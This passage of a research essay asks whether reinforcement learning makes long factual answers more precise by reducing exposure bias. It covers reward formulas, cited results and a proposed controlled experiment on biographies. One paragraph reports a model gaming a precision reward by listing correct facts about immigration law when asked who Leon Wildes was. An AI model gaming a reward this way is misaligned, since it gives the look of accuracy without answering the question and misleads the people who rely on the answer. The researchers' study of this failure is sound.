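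Supporters of the exposure bias explanation could reply that thinking before answering gives errors more chances to compound. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests such an "avalanche effect", but reports that supervising the reasoning didn't significantly improve long answers. Chen and colleagues' model reasoned at length before answering and was still 23 points more precise than the model they started with, so a long self-written prefix doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

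*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) also changes the reward, giving credit both for a correct final answer and for each reasoning sentence that the evidence supports.

#### Paying for precision

Chen and colleagues scored each long answer with the formula

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

where T is the number of claims, F the number that a web search supports, and B is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's and 0 otherwise. The settings λ and μ control how much detail and overall quality count. The main version used λ = 0 and μ = 0.1. An answer with nine supported claims out of ten earns 9/11, or 0.82, plus 0.1 if the judge prefers it. With this reward, unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer while supported ones increased, so the model hadn't become more precise simply by writing less.

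The model could still become more precise by stating correct facts about something else. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It called him an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. When the reward covered precision and detail but not overall quality, precision rose to 74.5%, but the judge preferred the new answers only 36.9% of the time. Other researchers have since designed rewards that also account for missing facts. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a model for stating facts that the original model had demonstrably learned, and *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) checks answers against a list of key points for each question.

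These results show that reinforcement learning can make long answers more accurate, but they don't show that it did so by reducing exposure bias. The reward changed which claims raised the model's score, and a model that learns to leave out doubtful claims will be more precise even if its errors never compounded. Training on newly generated answers also added little precision. DPO used a fixed set of answers that the model had written before this training, yet its precision was only 0.3 points below that of the main reinforcement learning version and only 1.9 points below that of a version rewarded for precision alone.

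Chen and colleagues reported one precision figure for whole answers. If exposure bias caused the errors, most of the improvement should be in the later claims, but an average can't show where it occurred.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have compared training on self-written prefixes with training on true ones for long factual answers while keeping everything else the same. Tang and Yang came closest, but they used short facts. *O$^2$PD* (2026) had a student model and a teacher model continue each other's partial solutions to 500 maths problems. Alone, the student solved 73.8% of the problems and the teacher solved 85.8%. The teacher did worse when given more of the student's solution, and the student did better when given more of the teacher's. This could mean that mistakes in a prefix harm the rest of the solution, but a longer prefix from the teacher also leaves the student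 less of the problem to solve.

A direct test would train two copies of one model on biographies of the same people. The first copy would continue openings that the model itself had written, including any errors. The second would continue accurate openings written by people, covering the same facts at the same length. Each copy would write only the next sentence, receive the same reward for each true claim, and train for the same number of steps. The researchers would then ask both copies for full biographies of other people and measure factual precision at each position in the text. They would have to specify which facts to include and vary their order, so that running out of facts couldn't explain a decline.

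Suppose that before training, a model's precision is 90% in its first ten claims and 80% in its last ten. If exposure bias causes the decline, training on self-written openings might raise these figures to 92% and 90%, while training on accurate openings raises them to 92% and 82%. If something else causes the decline, both kinds of training should lead to about 92% and 82%. If the model trained on self-written openings were ahead by as much in the first ten claims as in the last ten, its advantage would have to come from something other than less compounding of errors.

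The grader would have to check claims against documents rather than rely on a teacher model's predictions. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) reports that a teacher's guidance becomes less reliable as the student's prefix grows, which would put the first copy at a disadvantage.

A third copy could be trained to continue the model's own openings with the false claims corrected. If it did as well as the first copy, the benefit would come from training on text in the model's style. If only the first copy improved, the benefit would come from training on continuations of false claims, and the model might simply have learned to stop agreeing with them.
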